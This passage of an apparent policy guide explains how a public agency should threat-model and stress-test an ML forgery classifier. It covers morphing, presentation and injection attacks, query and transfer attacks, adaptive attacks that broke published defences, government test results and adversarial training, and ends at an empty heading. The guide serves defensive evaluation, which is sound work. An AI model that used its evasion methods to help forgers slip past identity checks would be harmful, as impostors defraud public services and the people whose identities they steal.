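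Several regimes provide for appeals, which can reveal genuine cards that were wrongly rejected but not forgeries that were accepted, because successful forgers have no reason to appeal. An agency that relies on appeals may therefore loosen its threshold unless attack tests reveal the forgeries it misses. No regime specifies those tests in detail, so the agency has to decide which attackers to simulate.

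## Deciding which attacks to plan for

An agency records its choice of attackers in a threat model, a written statement of who may attack the system, for what purpose, with what access and by what means. Testers work from it, and a reviewer can use it to judge whether the tests were hard enough. Academic threat models usually cover what the attacker knows, what the attacker can alter and what the attacker wants, the scheme that Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues use in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). An agency also has to consider what the output does to people and who pays for a mistake. It can work through five questions in order:

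1. What decision does the output drive?
2. Who gains if the output is wrong?
3. What can those people see and change?
4. How often can they try?
5. What does a success cost the public?

The benefits agency with the forgery classifier is a hypothetical example with invented figures. Its test set contains 10,000 claims, 9,500 with genuine identity documents and 500 with forged ones. The agency plans for an attacker who can alter the uploaded image and retry three times but cannot see the model. It needs a reason for each of these assumptions about the attacker, because a different attacker would require a different test.

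### The decision and who gains from an error

If the classifier flags a document, the claim waits for a caseworker; otherwise it moves on, which is what a forger wants. A saboteur would want false alarms instead. The fraud cases described below all involve impostors getting through, so the agency can reasonably give the saboteur a lower priority, as long as it records that decision.

The person who gains from an attack may be someone other than the applicant. Visitors to Australia can apply for a travel authority through a phone app that photographs the applicant's face and passport. Prince's 2025 presentation from the Department of Home Affairs, *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, described attempts to pass off pictures as live faces. In most cases the department suspected travel and immigration agents who make money from arranging visas.

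Some criminals sell passport fraud as a service. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* describes a package that gives an Albanian traveller an itinerary to Canada and a Slovenian passport with a photograph that blends the traveller's face with the owner's. Slovenian police reported in 2021 that they had seen more than 40 such cases, according to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*. A seller like this serves many clients and can learn from each attempt, so the benefits agency should not assume that its attacker is a beginner making a single claim.

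### What attackers can see and change

In the invented case, the forger controls the image until it reaches the agency's server. The forger can tell from a request for another upload that the last one failed, but doesn't see the score or the model.

The agency's list of possible changes should start with those people have already made. Prince ranks the attacks on the Australian app by the skill they needed. Trivial attacks involved photographing a printed picture or a screen and adjusting the angle until the app accepted it, a manual version of the trial and error that a black-box attack automates. Simple attacks used everyday editing tools to replace a background or add a moustache. Sophisticated attacks included suspected blends of two faces and the use of emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer and let someone submit a modified image.

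Face morphing blends photographs of two people into one image that can pass as either of them. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, warn that morphing tools are widely available and need little expertise. A fraudster can put a morph on a fake document to defeat a remote face match. The threat arises mainly where applicants supply their own photographs, and an agency can reduce it considerably by taking the photographs itself.

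People are poor at spotting morphs, so an agency's staff may not catch the ones its software misses. The University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* describes research with more than 570 participants, some of whom compared a suspect photograph with a trusted live one. On average, border guards were right about 64.7% of the time and face comparison experts 72.6%. A threat model that relies on human review should therefore include evidence of how well the reviewers perform.

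### How often attackers can try

In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and fraudulently claim unemployment benefits. According to Vassilev and colleagues, people wore masks, used deepfakes (AI-generated images or video that imitate a real person) or showed pictures and videos of somebody else.

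That number comes from a company that sells protection against fraud. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* reports that the company's chief executive said most apparent wrongful rejections were fraudsters the company had stopped. If the 80,000 attempts include some honest people who failed a check, the count is too high. It also leaves out every attack that succeeded unnoticed.

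Officials can easily report suspected fraud as if it were confirmed. WINK News' *ID verification company helps stop crooks looking to steal unemployment benefits* (2021) reported that, according to the head of Florida's unemployment agency, people had attempted almost a million fraudulent claims in January 2021. But ABC Action News' *Facial recognition meant to stop unemployment fraud is blocking legitimate applicants* reported that the state's own system had flagged 150,000 claims that month and that the agency had sent about 700,000 more to ID.me for verification. Those total about 850,000, so the "almost a million" may have included many claims that were only awaiting verification.

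The 5% share of forgeries in the invented test set is also not an estimate of real fraud. ID.me's chief executive told ABC Action News that the fraud rate was above 50% in the states the company had analysed, such as California and Arizona. If the agency reports results separately for genuine and forged documents, it can recalculate the totals when it learns more about the true share of forgeries.

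A limit on retries works only as well as the agency can recognise repeat attackers. US prosecutors said a New Jersey man used wigs and fake driving licences to get past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reported that he allegedly filed at least 78 false claims in California and that the state granted about 68 of them. ID.me said he had registered more than 300 devices and phone numbers in other people's names.

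In the invented case, a forger with 300 accounts would have 900 retries. That is close to the query counts at which black-box attacks succeed in research, though the forger would have to spread the search across many claims. The agency should therefore set the attempt limit in its threat model per attacker and explain how it links accounts that belong to the same person.

Attackers can also practise elsewhere before they attack. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US congressional audit office GAO, describes a June 2026 case in which someone used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried them in test environments and reported the results. A forger could similarly practise on a commercial document checker before using any of the three retries. Biometric Update's *AI fraud fuels debate over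 continuous identity verification* reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in July 2026 said fraud rings use AI to make thousands of synthetic identities, along with forged documents and deepfake videos.

### What a success costs the public

In the wig case, California paid out about $900,000 on roughly 68 claims, which puts the cost of one successful attack at roughly $13,000. The person whose identity was used may also have to prove later that an earlier claim was not theirs. Losses can be much larger when a single check protects a valuable payment. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, describes fraudsters in China who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check at a government tax office and obtained $77 million.

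Raff and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack by its cost, and use this to ask when a more robust model is worth having. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is worthwhile when

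*z* < *A* × *p*

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points. If an error caused by an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

*z* < *kAp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

For *k* = 10, the limit rises to about 8.7 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the rate of attack and the harm a successful attack does, and an agency may know neither well. The formula also treats accuracy as a single number. In the benefits case, much of the lost accuracy could be false alarms, which would hurt honest claimants while saving the agency money.

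Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not currently need robust models, but they make an exception for governments because hostile states may attack them. That reasoning applies better to a defence ministry than to an ordinary benefits office. Their other main exception is banks, which face constant attacks because of the potential reward. An office that pays out about $13,000 when a forgery succeeds has a similar problem.

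### Observed attackers or worst-case attackers

Security researchers disagree about how capable testers should assume attackers are. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and that threat models should account for the cost of an attack. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples.

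They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The company's analysts reviewed pages the detector was uncertain about. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Apruzzese and colleagues' conference slides give a larger total of 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 alone, most of them simply unlike anything in the training data.

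Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that all six attacks they considered, including evasion, poisoning and model extraction, were possible in practice. But researchers often assumed that attackers could alter more training data or send more queries than organisations usually allow. In most cases, outsiders either could query a model and see its outputs or had no access at all.

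*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect intruders on a network. Attackers cannot normally inspect these models or query them freely, and the paper notes, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade one. A benefits portal is more exposed because it has to accept uploads from the public and tell people when they need to resubmit.

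A serious weakness of testing only observed behaviour is that the observations come mostly from attacks that somebody noticed. The phishing researchers looked at pages that the detector was unsure about, so their sample would have excluded any page that it confidently accepted, which is the result a well-designed attack aims for. Science Norway reports that more than 1,000 passports with morphed photographs have been found in Europe, but nobody knows how many went undetected. Ngan and Grother note that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. The slides by Apruzzese and colleagues end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" as the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

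Attackers may also change their behaviour once an agency blocks the easy methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Its attacks got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, rather than calculating which changes will help.

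Worst-case testing can miss simpler attacks because of how testers define the worst case. A white-box test often permits only tiny changes to each pixel. Blurring or cropping an image changes many pixels by much more, so a classifier could pass the test and still fail against a forger with a basic photo editor. Defending against difficult attacks adds little while an easier one still works. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found that the easiest manipulation still open to an attacker determined how robust a phishing detector was, whichever type of model the researchers used.

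Query counts can also mislead testers. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal who cares more about time than the number of attempts, the third-placed team's attack may be the better one. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want estimates of the resources an attack requires to include human effort, which none of the 88 research papers they reviewed had measured.

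The benefits agency has good reason to base its main pass-or-fail requirement on an outsider with simple tools, since such attackers have the best record of success. It should also test a stronger attacker, to learn how much worse losses could get. The threat model should list the events that would add this stronger attacker to the main requirement. Theft of the model's files is an obvious one, because Raff and colleagues find robust models most useful after a security breach or where attackers can take the software apart.

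### Four public uses compared

The five questions lead to different attackers in different services, even when the underlying technology is similar.

| Use | Decision | Who gains from an error | What they can see and change | How often they can try | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Who gets an account, a payment or a travel document | Impostors and the agents who help them | Their own photographs and documents; usually learn whether they passed | Several times per account, across many accounts | Money or entry for an impostor, and trouble for the person whose identity they used |
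| Fraud scoring | Which claims staff hold or investigate | People who claim with stolen or invented details | Form entries, bank accounts and devices; may notice only a delay | Once per claim, across many claims | Wrongful payments that may continue until staff notice a pattern |
| Résumé screening | Which applications a recruiter reads | Applicants and paid résumé writers | All the text; usually learn only whether they got an interview | Once per vacancy, across many vacancies | A weaker appointment, and a lost chance for a better candidate |
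| Police face matching | Whom officers investigate | Someone who wants to avoid recognition | Their appearance on camera; rarely learn the result | Each time a camera records them, usually without feedback | A missed suspect, or an innocent person under investigation |

An attacker may not need to manipulate a fraud-scoring model if the agency lacks basic information. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that many US states could not tell when several unemployment payments were going to the same bank account. Until a state can detect shared accounts, testing its model against subtle changes to form entries is a poor use of its time.

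An employer that screens résumés with software has to decide what counts as an attack before anyone can measure how often attacks succeed. An applicant who rewrites a résumé to fit published criteria may be doing what the employer wants, while one who hides text that only the software will read is trying to deceive the employer.

One possible attack on police face matching is a printed patch on a hat, which researchers have shown can interfere with recognition. Raff and colleagues doubt its practical value, because an officer would probably notice the patch and it worked much less well on other recognition models. The first objection is weaker when nobody watches the footage until after a crime. The threat model therefore needs to cover where the camera is, who is watching and which face-matching model the police use.

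Under the threat model for the forgery classifier, testers take forged documents and alter only the uploaded images, with at most three retries on each claim and no access to the model. The threat model excludes staff who can reach the training data and suppliers who could tamper with the product. The agency has to name these exclusions and assign each to someone, because a good result against an outside forger is no evidence that the classifier is safe from staff or suppliers.

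## Testing how the classifier holds up under attack

In the invented case, testers first submit the 500 forged documents unaltered, and the classifier flags 475 (95%). They then alter the images within the attack budget, and the classifier flags only 300 (60%). With the same documents and threshold, the number of forgeries that get through rises from 25 to 200.

How much the 60% score counts as evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to break the classifier. If they made little effort, the score will be high, and a reader can't tell from the score alone how hard they tried.

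### What attacked accuracy means

Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Suppose a test set has *n* inputs. For each input *x*ᵢ, let *y*ᵢ be the correct label and *B*(*x*ᵢ) the set of all versions of the input that the attack budget allows, including the unaltered one. If *f* is the classifier, then

attacked accuracy = (number of inputs for which *f*(*x*′) = *y*ᵢ for every *x*′ in *B*(*x*ᵢ)) / *n*

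An input counts as a failure if even one change to it succeeds. The forger in the benefits case alters only forged documents, so the agency calculates the failure rate over the 500 forgeries and measures the false alarm rate separately on the 9,500 genuine documents.

Nobody can try every allowed version of a photograph. If the budget let just 1,000 pixels each take one of two values, there would be more than 10³⁰⁰ versions. Testers instead run an attack, which searches for one version that fools the model. Finding one proves that the model fails on that input, but a better search might succeed where this one didn't. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on attacked accuracy.

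Certified robustness is a proof that no allowed change to an input can alter the classifier's output. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because inputs without a proof may also be safe. If an attack makes the classifier fail on 40 of 100 inputs and proofs cover 35 of the other 60, accuracy under attack is between 35% and 60%, because a different attack might succeed on the remaining 25.

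The retry limit widens the gap between the definition of attacked accuracy and what testers measure. The definition assumes a forger who always picks an image that works, if one exists, but the forger in the threat model has only four submissions in which to find it. The agency's 60% is attacked performance against that more limited forger, so attacked accuracy could be much lower.

### Setting the budget and the baseline

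Before anyone runs an attack, the agency should write down the attack budget and the failure rate it will accept. It will have to choose that rate itself, since Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of risk tolerance because it depends too much on the application.

Researchers testing image classifiers often limit the change to each pixel, for example to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which would rule out blurring and cropping. For an uploaded card, a more sensible rule is to let testers edit the image in any way that leaves the card useful to the forger. The name and photograph must still support the false claim and be clear enough for a caseworker to make out.

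The budget also includes the number of attempts an attacker can make. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes that people who attack online identity checks work in private, where they can easily try again and again. The agency can run the test with its limit of three retries and again without it, to learn how much of its protection depends on recognising repeat attackers.

Next, testers measure clean performance in the conditions that claimants face. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial systems on genuine users. The systems detect presentation attacks, in which someone holds a mask, printed photograph or screen up to the camera. The vendors had set them to reject about 1% of genuine users.

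Seven of the nine systems kept the false alarm rate below 3% on all three phones when staff guided the volunteers in office light. Four did when volunteers took their own pictures through an app, and only one did in low light. One system rejected almost no genuine users in office light but 66% of them in low light on one of the phones.

Howard and colleagues ran no attacks, but their results affect how attack tests should be run. An agency that discovers such a problem after launch will probably loosen the threshold, which lets more forgeries through. Testers therefore need to run the attacks at the threshold the agency will use, and repeat them if that threshold changes.

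### Gradients, queries and substitute models

A gradient-based attack requires access to the model's internals. Testers choose a loss function, whose value should rise as the model gets closer to the wrong answer, and repeatedly adjust the image in the direction that raises it. An evaluator should ask how many steps they took, how many random starting points they used, and whether the loss rose steadily. If the loss jumped around, the search was not working and the model may have withstood the attack by luck. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that repeating an attack can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more.

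A query-based attack, which uses only the model's outputs, is slower than a gradient-based attack but can work where the gradient is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues note that even attacks that use only the final label can match gradient-based attacks if they run for long enough. Testers with full access to a model should therefore run both kinds.

Testers develop a transfer attack on a substitute model, and its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real model. Even two networks with the same design can differ a good deal internally. Tramèr and colleagues found that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so a model with no defence could score above 50% in a test that used only transfer attacks.

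The agency's 60% score comes from testers who could not see the model, and an undefended model might also have achieved it. The score shows how the classifier performs against such outsiders, but does not suggest that it would withstand someone who had stolen the model's files.

Testers usually start with the easiest attack and move on to harder ones. In the invented case, they use the first submission for the unaltered forgery, the first retry for an everyday edit such as blurring, and the other two retries for images they have tuned on a substitute model. They try both methods on every forgery that the classifier initially caught. The edits get 95 of these through and the tuned images get 115 through, with 35 counted in both figures. Together, the two methods get 95 + 115 − 35 = 175 more forgeries through, which reduces the number detected from 475 to 300.

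Detection is 76% under the edits alone and 72% under the tuned images alone, but a forger could try both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each image by the most successful attack on it, which gives 60%. Combining the attacks is fair here because together they fit within the three retries.

The agency can also plot the detection rate against the number of retries, to see whether it declines slowly or drops sharply at some point. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) did something similar for nine defences, testing each against query-only attackers of varying strength.

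### Claims data need different attacks

A fraud-scoring model that reads claim forms also needs attack tests, but methods designed for images do not carry over directly. An image is still valid after tiny changes to its pixels, but some form fields cannot change by tiny amounts. The number of children has to be a whole number, and there is no small step from "employed" to "self-employed". The fields also constrain one another. If testers change a date of birth, the stated age has to change with it, and the new date has to match the identity document.

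There is no obvious way to measure the size of a change to a claim form. Adding 50 to a monthly income is the same arithmetic as adding 50 to a house number, but the two changes are not comparable. The measure should reflect how much money and effort each change takes the attacker. Typing a false income may take neither, while getting a bank account in somebody else's name takes both. The attack budget can weight each field accordingly and allow any combination of changes whose total weight stays within a limit, provided the form remains consistent and the claim would still pay out.

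Many models for this kind of data combine decision trees, whose scores change in steps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. A tester who ran one would find no failures and might conclude the model was robust.

An advantage of tabular data is that testers can sometimes try every possible attack. If an attacker can change only three fields and each has 20 plausible values, there are 8,000 versions of a claim, and a computer can try them all. The result is then exact for the claims tested and those limits on the attacker.

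### How weak tests misled researchers

Researchers learned to insist on adaptive attacks, tailored to the defence under test, after many published defences had failed.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but not its exact parameters. Six of the ten methods were significantly less effective than people had believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. Tailored attacks defeated all ten, and five of the methods had added no robustness.

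One detector was a network trained to put manipulated images in a separate class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same type of attack at the defended network and succeeded every time, with images only about 10% more distorted than before. They also tested this type of detector on small colour photographs, which its designers had not claimed it could handle. It caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of ordinary images.

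The following year *Obfuscated Gradients* argued that a proper test requires testers to construct the attack after the developers have fully specified the defence. Only the threat model should limit what the testers do. If the developers then change the defence, the testers have to attack the new version.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and defeated every one with existing techniques. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that beat an earlier one, without considering how to adapt the attack to their own.

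One of the thirteen defences changed the network so that each layer kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image could then alter which values were kept, so the output jumped and the gradient was useless for guiding an attack. The designers reported that a version combined with another defence kept 50% accuracy under attack, but they had tested it only with transfer attacks and gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random nearby images at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

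Another defence added random noise to each image and treated unusual shifts in the model's scores as signs of an attack. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and detection fell to 17%. When they made the scores match under added noise as well, the defence detected none of the attacks but still flagged some ordinary images.

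Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. This limits what an agency can get from a software toolkit. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID Working Group, 2025) lists several open-source toolkits, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans, which are useful for running standard attacks. A supplier that has only run one of them on its default settings still has the harder task of designing attacks for its own defence.

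A tester can sometimes adapt an attack without mathematics or access to the model. For example, if the agency's classifier checks for traces of digital editing, the tester can print the edited card and photograph the print. The tester can go back to editing the file if the classifier checks for signs of a reprinted card.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no current defence is robust in practice, provably robust and workable at scale across the attacks that deployed systems face. If a supplier claims that its classifier performs well under attack, an agency should therefore expect a competent tester to find lower performance, and should budget for that test.

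### How uncertain the 60% is

The 500 forgeries are a sample, and another 500 would have given a slightly different result. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.60 × 0.40/500), or about 0.022. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. For clean detection, the same calculation gives about 93% to 97%.

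The testers used the same forgeries before and after the attack, so they can also calculate an interval for the drop in the detection rate. Of the 500 forgeries, 175 were caught before the attack but missed after it, a drop of 35 percentage points with an interval of about 31 to 39.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which forgeries the agency collected. They don't account for the possibility that somebody will find a better attack, which could only lower the result. The top of the interval, 64%, is therefore a reasonable upper limit for forgeries like these, but a better attack could push the result below the bottom of the interval, 56%.

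The calculation also assumes that the forgeries are independent. If they came from 50 templates with ten cards each, cards from the same template would tend to pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 within each template, the 500 forgeries would provide only as much information as about 135 independent ones (500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the interval would widen to about 52% to 68%. An agency can reduce this problem by collecting forgeries from more sources.

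### Government tests of face and document checks

An agency buying a face or document checker can compare it with results from government tests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 presentation attack detection algorithms from 45 developers. The test used about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine images. NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting people impersonating somebody else and, in a separate task, 27 of them on detecting people hiding their own identity.

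An algorithm can catch every attack by flagging everyone, so Ngan and colleagues fixed one error rate and measured the other. The table shows the best result any algorithm achieved on still images for each type of impersonation.

| Attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are flagged | Genuine images flagged when 1% of attacks get through |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
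| Printed photo or screen, with the frame usually visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in to hide the frame | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

NIST described only the attacks that several developers could detect well, so the hardest ones are unnamed. These were hard to detect even though all the attack methods were already public. Type 4 was even harder to detect when attackers were trying to hide their identity, and the best algorithm missed 62% of those attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

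Any single product would perform worse overall than the table suggests, because different algorithms led in different rows. Some of the samples are also small. There were 207 images of silicone masks, and zero misses in 207 independent trials is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%. Zooming in on a photograph, which takes no skill, raised error rates for every algorithm. For every type of impersonation, combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm.

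NIST ran the algorithms on archived images, so nobody adjusted an attack after seeing how a particular algorithm responded. The evaluation is therefore closer to a test against Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker than to an adaptive test. NIST also left out injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a digital image directly into the system instead of holding something up to a camera. The forger in the benefits case uploads a file, so a good NIST result would be little evidence that an algorithm can detect that attack.

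#### The homeland security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested commercial systems for remote identity checks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a first round in which 12 document checkers examined 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS did not release detailed results for these products but recommended choosing ones with error rates below 10%. In the round's face tests, testers made more than 1,200 attacks. Four systems stopped all of them, while one missed 88% of the attacks that used screens and printouts.

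The next round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, included the published test closest to the invented case. Seven products checked genuine documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes that a DHS forensic laboratory helped make. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, only one product met the minimum standards for both accepting genuine documents and stopping fakes. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes.

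The hypothetical classifier misses 5% of forgeries before anyone alters them, which would put it among the better products in that test. A real document checker bought by an agency may therefore miss more than 5%, even before adaptive testing.

Face checks did better in the rally, although Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that results varied widely. Of the 12 systems that required no action from the user, eight met the minimum standard for genuine users, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. That system, from the company Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. A buyer who tested the systems only on genuine users would have found most of them satisfactory.

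The same split appears in tests of face morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH* is an ongoing test of morph detection software, and its latest report came out in January 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a presentation by Mei Ngan of NIST on face recognition algorithms from five leading developers. The algorithms' overall miss rates had fallen markedly in seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had decreased little, if at all.

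### When the vendor allows only queries

Many vendors will not let a buyer inspect the model. M-25-21 accepts querying as one alternative for federal agencies, and it is a workable way to test. The Maryland Test Facility, which runs the DHS tests, publishes interface specifications for vendors to implement so that it can send documents to their systems and collect the answers. The TAID Working Group describes a German toolkit, IABG's safeAI-kit, that needs only query access for most of its evaluation methods, though some methods give more detail with access to the model.

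In the benefits case, query access is enough to test the main threat model, because the forger has no more access than the testers. Submitting 500 forgeries up to four times each takes at most 2,000 queries. To simulate a forger with hundreds of accounts, testers could pick 50 forgeries and allow 1,000 queries on each, or up to 50,000 in total. The confidence interval would be wide, up to 14 percentage points either way, but the test would show whether a patient attacker gets through much more often. The vendor has to lift its normal limits on a test copy of the system to allow this.

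Testers should also submit some images several times without changing them. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied relied on random sampling, and it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same unaltered image until the model misclassified it. If the errors were independent, at least one of four submissions would be misclassified about 19% to 34% of the time.

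A model on the vendor's servers can change during the test. Testers can detect many such changes by sending a fixed set of images at the start, in the middle and at the end, and comparing the answers. The agency should also hold back some forgeries for the next test, since the vendor might add those it has already seen to its training data.

If testers can only query the classifier and find no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts, the classifier might be robust, or 1,000 attempts might be too few. They cannot inspect the gradient to find out which. They also cannot check where the training data came from or whether anyone tampered with it.

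Backdoors are especially hard to find this way. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, concludes that testing for every possible trigger is intractable. It suggests simulating a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and checking whether the monitoring system notices. The benefits agency could do this without the model by replacing some of the classifier's answers in a test environment. That would test the agency's monitoring but not show that the product is free of backdoors.

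### Records that let someone repeat the test

A reviewer should be able to rerun the attack and get roughly the same number. For that, the agency needs to keep:

- the exact version of the model, the threshold, and any processing of the image before it reaches the model
- the attack budget and the date the agency fixed it
- the original forgeries, where they came from, and every altered version that testers submitted
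- the system's answer to each submission, including errors and timeouts
- the attack code with its settings, random seeds, number of steps and number of queries
- who ran the attacks, what they knew about the defence, and how many hours they spent
- the attacks that failed

Testers often leave out the list of failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers showed only the final successful attack, so readers could not learn how the researchers had found it or what else they had tried. The list also lets a reviewer judge how thorough the search was. The altered forgeries are working fakes, so the agency should control access to them as it would for other security material.

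### Signs of a worthless result

Some faults are visible in a test report without rerunning anything:

- The report gives only overall accuracy, which in the invented case falls by just 1.75 percentage points under attack.
- It gives a detection rate without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. A checker that rejects nearly everyone will catch most forgeries.
- The testers chose their attacks before the developers finished the defence, or used only transfer attacks.
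- The supplier chose the test forgeries, or took them from a public dataset. Howard and colleagues warn that developers can train on public datasets, which makes results look better than they would be on new data.
- A larger attack budget doesn't lower the score. With no limit at all, a tester could replace the forgery with a picture of a genuine card, and the classifier should then flag it no more often than other genuine cards. If detection stays high, the attack is broken. Tramèr and colleagues saw this sign in the published test of one defence, where even attacks with unreasonably large limits had failed to bring accuracy down to zero.
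- Random changes work better than targeted ones. On that same defence, standard attacks made little headway, but a few thousand random trials took accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%.
- The report counts crashes as successes for the defence. If the attack software stopped on 60 forgeries, those 60 are untested, and adding them to the total the classifier caught would raise the detection rate by up to 12 points.

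## Choosing defences and counting their costs

In the invented case, 200 of the 500 forgeries get through once testers alter the images. The agency can respond by changing the model, the data it learns from, or the service around it. These defences stop different attacks and burden different people. For example, longer training costs the developer money, and extra false alarms delay honest claimants.

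### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it is still learning and training it on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's internal numbers, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *δ* for a change to the image. *S* is the set of changes that the attack budget allows. The loss *L* is high when the model's answer is wrong, and E means the average over all images. The inner part looks for the worst permitted change to each image. The outer part adjusts the model to keep the average loss low after those changes.

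The training program attacks the current model with projected gradient descent, updates the model on the results, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They used seven attack steps per image, so each update took about eight gradient calculations instead of one. The method also needs large networks, because small ones trained against a strong attack ended up putting every image in the same class.

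Training against an attack that needs less compute can leave the model with no real protection. Networks trained at this budget on images from the one-step fast gradient sign method learned to handle those images but still failed against the multi-step attack. An assessor should therefore ask which attack and budget the developer used in training.

The protection may not extend far beyond the changes in *S*. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply once the changes were slightly larger than those used in training. The developer of a forgery classifier therefore needs to train it on blurred and cropped images, as well as images with tiny pixel changes.

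Some versions of adversarial training have a setting that controls how much clean accuracy to give up. *SORA* (2026) describes a widely used one, TRADES, which adds a second term to the ordinary loss on clean images. This term measures how far an allowed change can move the model's output, and it is multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. A higher weight favours robustness over clean accuracy.

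*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varies how often training uses unaltered images. One of its networks classified 94.19% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with no attack, 82.62% when each pixel could change by 2 steps, and 48.27% when it could change by 8. Doubling the weight on unaltered images raised accuracy with no attack to 94.56% but lowered accuracy at 8 steps to 46.63%. On a smaller network, the same adjustment improved both figures, so a developer may find a setting that improves one without lowering the other.

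### Randomized smoothing

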